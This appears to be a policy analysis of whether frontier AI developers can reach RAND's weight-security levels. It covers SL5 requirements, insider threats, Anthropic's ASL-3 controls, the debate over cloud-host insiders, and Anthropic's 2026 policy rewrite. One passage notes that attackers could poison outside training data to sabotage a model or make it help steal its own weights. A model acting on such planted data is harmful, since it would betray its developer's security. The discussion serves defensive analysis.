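A company that buys many chips can ask for better ones, and could have done so earlier. The state can also contribute its own technology. Nevo wants the US government to release or license methods of resisting tampering and suppressing emissions, some of which it has withheld as too sensitive. Thiergart and colleagues also mention the Trusted Foundry programme, a government scheme for buying components from vetted suppliers. Private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

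The main obstacle to securing software is the amount of it. Nevo notes that leading AI developers may have up to billions of lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw. The proposal calls for the NSA to help audit this code and for DARPA, the US defence research agency, to supply tools that rewrite unsafe programs or prove mathematically that programs do what they should. A company could pay for much of this itself, and it could also run less code near the weights. Thiergart argued in 2025 that SL5 requires developers to "radically reduce complexity" in their systems, which is laborious but requires no secret knowledge.

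Attackers could hide harmful material in the data a developer collects from outside, to sabotage a model or make it help them steal the weights. Neither companies nor governments have a solution to this problem. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it, but admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They think fully addressing the threat will take research breakthroughs.

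### People and intelligence

The case for needing the state's help is strongest for threats from a firm's own staff. Under the draft standard, a developer sorts its staff into five levels of trust. Only those at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Every employee completes a private version of the US security clearance questionnaire. The company checks the answers against the information it can lawfully access, and repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months.

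A foreign intelligence service might still recruit someone with a clean public record, and an employer can't see the government files that might reveal the connection. Privacy and employment laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may therefore need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

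The government's current clearance system would not solve the problem either. Thiergart called it too slow for the AI industry and said that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. By her informal assessment, some of them may be irreplaceable in critical positions. Nevo proposes that US security agencies design a faster kind of screening for AI workers, with exceptions to employment law if necessary, and cites the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. If the precedent fits, the government would not have to employ the people it vets, and a change in the law might solve much of the problem.

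Companies also have no good substitute for a state's knowledge of its enemies. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service has approached an engineer or tampered with a particular supplier's equipment. Nevo wants US agencies to collect such information about threats to AI systems, report it regularly and in emergencies, and speed up clearances so that key employees can read it. Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, because commercial testers cannot imitate some of these techniques.

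Developers can hire former government security experts, and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed to the SL5 standard. But these experts' knowledge goes out of date, and secrecy laws limit what they may tell a private employer. Even a company that had put every SL5 measure in place would not know whether the measures worked unless they were tested by an attacker as capable as a top state.

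### Techniques are harder to contain than weights

All this would protect the weights but not the methods used to create them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain such methods, and the experts they consulted thought many of the non-technical ways were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. For instance, an employee may innocently give away a method in a conference talk.

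Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still think the problem is tractable. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know a whole method. They adapt RAND's five security levels to it. The first two levels are mostly good ordinary practice, and many frontier developers may have reached them already. At the top two, developers would have to work in isolated, shielded rooms, vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, and think some may be impossible without government help.

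A developer might reasonably secure its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. This makes sense for someone who mainly fears that a thief will run a dangerous model, but much less sense if the main fear is losing a lead in the AI race.

### Could SL5 be impractical even with state help?

A more pessimistic view is that SL5 is the wrong goal for general AI development, even with government funding. AI companies grow by hiring quickly from many countries, sharing ideas freely among researchers and selling their models to millions of people over the internet. SL5 would disrupt all three. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, a developer that accepted this disruption would still lose its weights to a top state.

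Advocates of SL5 partly concede the point about customers. RAND wrote that developers need more research before they can serve users from a system that meets SL5. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at that level. The network in the SL5 standard is for training, research and internal use, and the public cannot reach it.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research. They expect such a company to earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it would give up less by cutting the model off from the internet. It could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres. SL5 may therefore be practical for one model at a critical time, even if it is impractical for AI development in general. A developer could use Nevo's pilot centres for this, moving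 a finished model there if it turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

The claim that nothing can stop a top state is harder to answer because the evidence is mostly secret. Still, a defence can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Thiergart thinks developers could at least make theft require much more of an attacker's resources. The most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, so spending more on one target would leave them with less for others.

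### A physical limit or work not begun?

Some of the limits look permanent. Somebody has to have access to the weights, and in ordinary use a chip has to read them. A model that answers strangers' questions also reveals some of its capabilities, and a rival that collects enough answers can train an imitation on them. No developer can therefore reduce the risk to zero. But SL5 does not require zero risk, and nothing in RAND's study or the draft standard shows that meeting it is physically impossible.

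Most of the other obstacles exist because people have not yet built, researched or authorised what is needed. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that the effort was "probably about three years late". By that estimate, it should have begun in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few AI companies could have paid for it. She wanted the work finished within one to two years, but the standard that she and her colleagues drafted the following spring has a target of 2028 or 2029, and they are not certain that chip makers will have suitable chips ready by then.

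Even if firms meet SL5, they may do so too late for its main purpose. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 task force, warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

RAND's judgement was therefore right about 2024, in that no developer could have bought SL5 that year at any price. It gives developers less of an excuse for what they did afterwards, because RAND warned in the same study that some of the work might take years and advised developers who needed high security soon to start on the slowest parts while still finishing the easier ones. RAND also named measures that it considered urgent for developers at the time. Developers don't need a security clearance to ask a chip maker for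 better memory protection, look for a site for an isolated data centre or reduce the amount of code that runs near their models' weights.

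## How much have developers done of what they could do alone?

In 2024 RAND listed eight measures that it considered critical to protecting model weights and urgent for frontier developers, which had not yet fully implemented them. It thought a developer could achieve "most" of them within about a year if it made them a priority. It did not say which would take longer, though it marked confidential computing as harder than the others. Hardly anything on the list depends on government records, legal powers or secret technology. So if a developer read the list in mid-2024 and still lacked most of the measures in the second half of 2025, infeasibility cannot explain why.

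In May 2025, about a year after RAND's list, Anthropic described its security in some detail. That account and the arguments that followed it show fairly well how far one company got.

### RAND's urgent measures

The list starts with a plan for defending the weights, based on who might try to steal them and how. The developer then keeps all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reduces the number of people with access. It hardens the model's interfaces to stop people and programs from copying the model through them. It also sets up a programme against insider threats, builds several layers of defence in case one fails, hires outside testers who can imitate the attackers it is worried about, and uses confidential computing.

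RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that better interfaces would make it easier to limit access, because many researchers need to use a model but do not need to read the weight file.

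A simple calculation shows why the number of accounts with access matters. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of taking over any given employee's account in a year, independently of the others. If 100 accounts can open the weights, the thief has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one. With 20 accounts, the chance is 18%. If a second authorised person has to approve every request, the thief needs two accounts, and the chance falls to 26% with 100 accounts and less than 2% with 20. The 1% is invented, and a thief might trick the second person into approving a plausible request. But reducing the number of accounts and requiring approval clearly work much better together than separately, and a company can do both with existing technology.

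### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model at the time. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but activated them because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The security safeguards consisted of more than 100 new controls.

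Anthropic regarded only one of the four as unusual, a limit on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights, like the one in the later SL5 draft. Security software can also block traffic that rises suspiciously. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed. It did not say what the limits were, so outsiders cannot calculate whether a theft would take hours or months. Anthropic also wrote that the work had forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems, which suggests that it had not fully understood this before.

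Under the second control, employees who want access to the weights have to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval, and the access then expires automatically. Anthropic discussed this arrangement in a July 2023 post, well before RAND's list. The third control allows only approved programs to run on staff computers. Together with monitoring software, this blocks what Anthropic called "less sophisticated malware". The last adds reviews and digital signatures to changes in important code. Anthropic has Claude help with the routine reviews and says that the measures do not significantly slow its engineers. Three of the four controls are established practice at other security-conscious companies.

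Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls in October 2024 and still keeps it on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Together, the list and the May 2025 account allow a rough comparison with RAND's measures.

| RAND's measure | What Anthropic reported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan against weight theft | Analysis of six routes of attack, with outside advice and simulated attacks | Defence against states that target the company |
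| Few, monitored copies | Restricted storage locations, monitoring of access | The number of copies, including those at cloud companies |
| Few people with access | Temporary access, with a second person's approval | How many people can ask for it |
| Hardened interfaces | Preliminary limits on outgoing data; a plan for research tools that give no direct access to weights | The size of the limits and how many staff use such tools |
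| Insider-threat programme | A plan for one, and controls against insiders without access to the weights | Protection against insiders with access |
| Layers of defence | More than 100 new controls | How independent the layers are |
| Outside testing | Hired attackers, audits, rewards for finding flaws | The results |
| Confidential computing | Not among the controls it described | Whether the company used it anywhere |

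By its own account, Anthropic had begun or completed work on seven of the eight within about a year. It admitted that its controls still had exceptions and bypasses, which it was trying to reduce. Some plans from 2024, such as several levels of staff clearance and regular sweeps for listening devices, do not appear in the 2025 account. Anthropic may not have dropped them, because it left some controls out of the account.

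Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security in May 2025. Its policy had anticipated needing 5% to 10%, so the share was close to the minimum, and it included "security-adjacent" jobs, which the company did not define. The share is also a poor guide to spending, since a company can buy equipment and hire contractors without adding to its staff.

Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and made what Anthropic called important suggestions. Anthropic did not name the auditors or describe their suggestions in its account. It also listed several general security certificates, such as ISO 27001. These show that a company manages security in an orderly way, but many ordinary software firms have them, and they do not show that the company could stop a capable thief from getting the weights.

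### Which attackers ASL-3 leaves out

The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal model weights. It covers political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic justified leaving them out by saying that further testing should confirm the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. That reasoning addresses the worry about weapons better than the worry that a rival state will use the model to catch up.

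Anthropic reduced the list further on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic described this change as a minor revision.

Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because "sophisticated" refers to access, not skill. A basic insider has no access, even temporarily, to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has such access or can ask for it. The company therefore promised protection against employees who could not reach the weights in the course of their work, but not against those who could.

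ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is a significant omission. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk and deserve a major effort, and courts have convicted employees of stealing trade secrets. RAND's SL3 is also meant to stop an insider with access, so ASL-3 requires less than SL3 on this point despite the similar name. The exclusion may matter for outside attackers too. One participant in a LessWrong discussion pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If many technical employees count as sophisticated insiders, a criminal group that hacks one of them gets that employee's access. The rule that a second person must approve each request reduces this danger but does not remove it.

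The timing of the change suggests that Anthropic may have weakened the standard because it was about to miss it. The company may instead have been clarifying what some of its staff had always taken the standard to mean. Either way, the revised standard no longer covers one of the hardest problems that a company can work on by itself.

### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Copies of Claude also run on other companies' computers. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. He argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Claude's weights are presumably in a large number of ordinary data centres, since Amazon and Google both offer it in many regions and Microsoft had just announced that it would do so too. A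 senior executive at one of these companies could order a corporate espionage team to steal the weights. The team would have almost unlimited access to the machines, could alter the entry logs and could probably read the weights from memory.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider it worth trying within a year at about 6%. But he thought it could become worthwhile. In his example, 30% of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises its chance of having the best model by 10%, and the chance of discovery is 10%. If the increase is ten percentage points, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. Theft would then pay unless discovery cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. The entrepreneur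 Max Hodak objected that executives would face prison and do not treat a felony as an investment decision. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had committed emissions fraud with less to gain.

Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 to its cloud partners without exceptions. This agrees with the May 2025 account, in which Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the 14 May revision had dealt with the problem by excluding sophisticated insiders.

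Holden Karnofsky, who works on the company's policy, also considered the threat out of scope. He noted that US government guidance seemed to support calling anyone with authorised access an "insider", whoever employs them. At the current level of capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers would stop them.

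These replies are consistent with each other, because a cloud company can have every ASL-3 control and still be unable to stop its own most privileged staff. It is difficult to decide who those people are. Karnofsky had understood "sophisticated insiders" as people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and could not find out why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas Habryka and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

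But his narrower definition does not settle the matter in Anthropic's favour. Most data-centre managers presumably have no authority to open the weights, so they would not count as sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic would still have to be protected against them. Karnofsky guessed that these managers would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but said he was not confident.

The participants also disagreed about whether the theft would be physically possible. One cited Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that its own employees cannot reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would compromise Amazon's claims. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on what a data centre would need to withstand such attacks, and most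 of those measures are not standard practice. Thiergart and colleagues lend him some support, reporting that makers of commercial AI chips do not promise resistance to physical attack. NCC Group's findings make theft by a lone technician unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against theft by a skilled team with its employer's help.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached its definition of insiders to the phrase "internal employees", which is an odd way to describe an executive at Google. Karnofsky's view of the practical risk is reasonable for the models of 2025. Habryka did not call the arrangement especially reckless, and his main concern was whether the policy meant anything.

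The dispute also shows why confidential computing was on RAND's list. If the chips kept the weights encrypted in memory and resisted tampering, who owned the data centre would matter much less. Anthropic cannot produce such chips alone, but it can decide how many companies and data centres receive its weights, and it has chosen to offer Claude widely.

### Karnofsky's verdict on the effort

By February 2026 Karnofsky had led a complete rewrite of Anthropic's policy, and he judged that the old policy's effect on security had been partly a success and partly a failure. It had led Anthropic to build up its security staff and skills more aggressively than it otherwise would have, which he thought was good. The company had also concentrated more on protecting model weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. He thought those limits had been a reasonable bet, but worried that the emphasis had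 drawn effort away from the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

Karnofsky also described confusion among colleagues about what ASL-3 required. Some believed it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it did not cover such employees. He thought Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, Anthropic could have met its published standard without its most distinctive security measure, and the standard required less than the company could do.

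His testimony has some weight because it does not flatter his employer. But he was explaining why he had replaced the old policy, so he had a reason to stress its faults. He also argues that a company should not try to secure itself against states while its rivals carry on, and someone with that view is likely to value ordinary security more than an expensive barrier around the weights.

If Anthropic did neglect small improvements, that counts against the infeasibility explanation, because these are the improvements a company can most easily make alone. But it is weak evidence that the company didn't believe in the danger, because at the time it was working hard on a new kind of defence against the theft of weights. People who thought the danger imaginary would have had little reason to put this work ahead of ordinary security, which protects the business whether or not the danger is real.

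Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a plan with security goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and will openly grade its progress on them. Anthropic writes in the plan that it will need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, the first of which is preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. The company therefore does not claim that its work in 2025 was enough for the models it expects to build.

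### Other developers

OpenAI described its protection of weights much more briefly. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the company said it was "continuing to invest" in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders. It shared the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only with Microsoft, and other customers could use its most capable models only through an online interface.

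In the statement, OpenAI mentioned several of RAND's measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights and running insider programmes, but gave no numbers and did not say which class of attacker it expected to stop. RAND still found gaps at frontier developers in its 2024 study, which came after the statement. Habryka's argument about hosts also applies to OpenAI, since Microsoft has copies of its weights.

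The press reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security. This is good evidence that the company took theft seriously by then. It also implies that, a year after RAND's list, OpenAI could still make improvements alone. The reports do not show whether it acted out of fear of catastrophe or to keep its techniques from competitors.

Google DeepMind's safety framework records how much security the company thinks a model will need, which may differ from what it has in place. Google has far more experience than a young AI company of defending itself against states, but RAND lists it, along with Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies, among organisations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

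The clearest public evidence about Meta's security is the leak of one of its language models, which appeared online in March 2023. RAND had this leak and one from the French company Mistral in mind when it wrote that top models had already leaked. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the second leak in January 2024. Both happened before RAND made its recommendations, so they show how loosely some developers handled weights before then, but not how they have handled them since. Meta has also deliberately published the weights of many of its models, and a developer has no reason to guard copies of a file that anyone can download.

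This evidence does not show which companies are more secure. Anthropic disclosed more weaknesses in its account than OpenAI did in its short statement, but that does not mean it is less secure than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Even a developer's own staff may not know how good its defences are. RAND notes that most sophisticated, well-resourced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, so the absence of a known theft is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

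Outside estimates are correspondingly vague. In 2024 RAND reported that many of its experts generally believed a wide range of organisations had already adopted many of the measures in its study, especially those at the lower levels. In July 2026 RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures for protecting techniques, which are those at the first two levels of the scale for techniques. Formal controls on insiders begin at the third level, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

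### The part within a company's reach

A developer can stop the attackers that SL1 to SL3 are meant to stop without the state's help. It can also take most of RAND's urgent measures alone. Anthropic reported progress on nearly all of these measures in about a year, with roughly one employee in twenty working on security. Other frontier developers could have made a similar effort, since the measures Anthropic described require money and organisation more than special knowledge. If a developer had not completed most of the urgent measures by the second half of 2025, it had given them a lower priority than RAND recommended.

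Protection against insiders with access is harder to judge. A company can record every use of the weights, require approval for it, build tools that hide the weights file from staff, and watch for unusual behaviour. It still cannot be sure of stopping a skilled engineer who knows all these defences, and Karnofsky may be right that Anthropic could not have had that assurance by May 2025. That difficulty is a reason to describe the remaining risk precisely and keep reducing it. Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, although the standard no longer covered them.

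At SL4, the main obstacles are the developer's reliance on other companies and its own commercial interests. RAND suggested that its SL5 measures needed help from the national security community, but did not suggest this for SL4. A developer depends on its suppliers for confidential computing, and it would have to persuade or pay cloud companies to change their data centres. It could reduce its dependence on them by keeping its most capable model in fewer places, though it would lose some customers.

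Infeasibility therefore explains very little of any failure to reach SL3, apart from the problem of insiders with access. It explains part of the shortfall at SL4, because suppliers were not ready, and most of it at SL5. These judgements are about what companies could have done if they had accepted the expense and inconvenience. Some accepted more of both in 2026, when they paused work and reassigned staff to strengthen their safeguards, so at least part of what they had left undone was feasible.

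## Would stronger security mean slowing down, and have developers accepted that?

Strong security slows a developer down in two ways. Engineers have to leave other work to build it, and then everyone has to work under its restrictions. One explanation for weak security is that leaders sincerely fear their models but won't accept this delay while their rivals carry on. Anthropic has come close to saying this itself. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted some delay, which gives a rough idea of how much they will tolerate.

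### How strong security slows the work

AI research proceeds through many small experiments. A researcher changes some code, trains a model, looks at the results and asks a colleague what went wrong. Most of these steps take longer on an isolated network, because researchers can't download software from the internet when they need it and someone has to check the code and data they bring in.

Suppose an experiment takes five working days and isolation adds a sixth. The company now finishes five experiments in the time it used to take for six, so after a year it is two months behind a previously equal rival that did not add the extra day. The loss is larger if AI systems speed up research, because an extra day of checks halves the pace when an experiment takes only one day. These numbers are invented, and a company could automate many of the checks. Anthropic has built trial environments to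 measure the loss of productivity, but it gave no figure when it reported on them in October 2026.

Limits on access also slow research. Researchers often examine a model's internal numbers to learn why it behaves as it does, and under strict rules they have to wait for permission or use a tool that shows them less. Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports on its models, and until July 2026 it promised to show the unredacted versions to all staff with ordinary clearance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now requires it to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see versions with a few deletions. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can object if a report understates a danger.

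Vetting slows hiring. If a background investigation takes six months, a new engineer contributes only half a year's work in the first year, and a rival without such checks may hire the best candidates first. The largest cost may be lost sales, since a company that keeps its best model offline can sell only weaker ones. Sales pay for the chips that train later models, so lost sales also slow research.

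These costs rise steeply towards the top of RAND's scale. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but that this might not hold at higher levels. The cost explanation therefore applies mainly to SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop states.

### Karnofsky's case against acting alone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has defended the refusal. He starts from the old policy, which people generally took to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached the next danger thresholds. In February 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could plausibly be ready in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect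 would be similar. For instance, it might have to offer its models only in very limited settings.

He thinks that if Anthropic did this alone, some companies close behind the leaders would see the pause as an opportunity. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain if both held back, because he does not think every rival wants to hold back. Anthropic similarly argues in the policy itself that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

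Karnofsky doubts that a company's pause would work as an alarm at present, because being unable to show that a model is safe is far from being able to show that it is dangerous. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it could show neither, and more than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused on such evidence would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He adds that a call for a general slowdown is more credible from a company that is winning.

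Karnofsky also believes that the promise did harm before anyone had to keep it. Anthropic would have to slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not, or that the safeguards were on track. He felt that pressure, though he does not think it led the company to make unreasonable judgements. He wanted state-proof security to become a recommendation to the whole industry, but he does not rule out that Anthropic should pause alone in some future situation.

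Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic might achieve security strong enough to keep out state attackers if it stopped work for long enough. In his view, then, such security is infeasible only for a company that wants to keep up with its rivals.

The argument depends heavily on how much more careful Anthropic is than the companies that would overtake it. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic leads, and that a pause for security would cut this to 8% but lower Anthropic's chance of leading from 60% to 30%. If the risk under a rival leader is 15%, the pause raises the overall risk from 12% to 12.9%. If the risk under a rival is 11%, the pause lowers the overall risk from 10.4% to 10.1%. With these figures, the pause raises the overall risk only if the risk under a rival is above 12%, which is two percentage points higher than under Anthropic without a pause.

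Anthropic is badly placed to judge that difference, because the staff of almost any developer can believe that theirs is the careful company, and each would then have a reason to keep going. The length of the pause matters too, since someone who is right to refuse a pause of several years might still be wrong to refuse one of several weeks.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre, trace the history of the commitment's escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. Under the second version, it could lower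 its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with a high standard, which it might lower if its rivals did not share it. It now starts with a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause whenever it cannot keep the risk acceptable, but the new version did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

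Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the higher requirements were very hard to meet alone. To illustrate the last point, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach.

The quotation is accurate, but it supports less than Anthropic needed. RAND was writing about SL5 in 2024. According to Williams and Freund, the standard that Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its recommendations corresponds to SL4, which RAND did not say was impossible. Anthropic had left its highest standards largely undefined and may have expected some of them to require SL5. Still, RAND's judgement cannot explain why the company withdrew a promise of SL4, though Karnofsky's argument about time and rivals can.

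In the current version, Anthropic still promises to delay, but the promises depend on other companies. They apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay if necessary.

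Neither situation looks likely. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. It would also need strong evidence about every relevant rival's safety measures, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a promise applies. In a third case, where one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

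Anthropic did add a disclosure requirement. If it decides that the risk from the industry's models is high but goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it must publish what it knows about its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, and what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some safeguards depend on rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. This resembles Anthropic's old escape clause. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is closer to Anthropic's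 new approach. The company presented its measures as recommendations to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did.

### What Anthropic recommends and what it plans

Anthropic now publishes its recommendations for the industry next to its own plans, so readers can see how much the two differ. The table shows the security parts of the July 2026 version.

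| What the AI can do | Security recommended for all developers | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3 |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Automate AI research, or greatly speed up progress | Roughly SL4, and protection against insiders with the most access | "Moonshot" security research; records of all critical development work, which AI systems search for threats |

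Under Anthropic's definition, its models would cross the last threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They would also cross it if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to increase further. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate research of this kind as early as the beginning of 2027.

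At that point Anthropic would want every frontier developer to have roughly SL4, but it does not promise to have SL4 itself. It promises to have carried out some ambitious security research. Under the recommendation, developers would need to defend themselves only against attackers outside a credible international safety regime. No such regime exists, so for now this does not reduce the number of attackers they must defend against. If Anthropic is right about the timing and the danger, it may soon be running a model with less protection than it thinks safe.

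Williams and Freund credit Anthropic for setting specific goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public plan for closing such gaps. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists those it has finished or changed. The first security goal was to choose one to three moonshot projects by 1 April. The candidates included a study of confidential computing at every stage of a model's development, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a trial in which even researchers would use models only through an interface, without direct access to the weights. These three are similar to measures on RAND's 2024 list.

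Anthropic chose two others. One was a small imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks and physical protection, to find out what the company would need and how much productivity it would lose. The other was a way to verify that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would help detect tampering but not prevent theft.

Anthropic had planned to finish the first stage of the secure environment, a list of components with cost and time estimates, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on a broad set of ordinary security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

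By 19 October it was more optimistic. It reported that it had built trial environments, examined the systems that would take longest to change, and begun putting some of the controls into production. It planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". It judged the goal "broadly achieved", although it had given little attention to physical security, which was part of the original goal. The second project had led it to sign all the text its models produce internally, which exposed one harmless error.

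Anthropic grades its own progress, and the public version of the Roadmap leaves out details that might help attackers, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Still, the change over five months is informative: isolated systems looked doubtful for the next year or two in May, when few people were working on them, but at least part of the idea looked practical by October. Running a finished model in isolation is much easier than doing all research that way, so Anthropic may still be right that full isolation is years away.

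Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of the ordinary improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of its data centres to the list, which matters more now that it is building its own centres. The list includes no promise of SL4. If Anthropic's forecast about automated research is right, the dangerous model could arrive several months before the company finishes these improvements.

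### The critics' replies

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the honesty of the change but thinks Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. In his view, the company must accept the loss of trust even if the new policy is better. The old escape clause applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, so that Anthropic would add little to the danger. Under the new policy, as he reads it, Anthropic is willing to cross a threshold first. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the company has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself.

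He also worries that companies will be able to excuse almost anything by pointing to a worse competitor. Some developer will always be less careful than Anthropic, and a company that goes ahead for this reason has chosen to take part in the race. Karnofsky would largely agree with that description, but he thinks taking part does less harm than leaving.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They accept that acting alone is a real problem. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. They expect that a published report admitting a high risk and defending the release anyway will not have the same effect. They point out that Anthropic could have made other promises without losing the race, such as a minimum number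 of staff for its safety goals. They also argue that if the company believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

That last point bears on whether developers believe in the danger, because a developer that drops a promise on the ground that everyone has to act together should be trying hard to get everyone to act. Anthropic also observed that its thresholds had not produced a consensus about the danger, and another common complaint from critics was that nobody should have expected one before the company made a public sacrifice.

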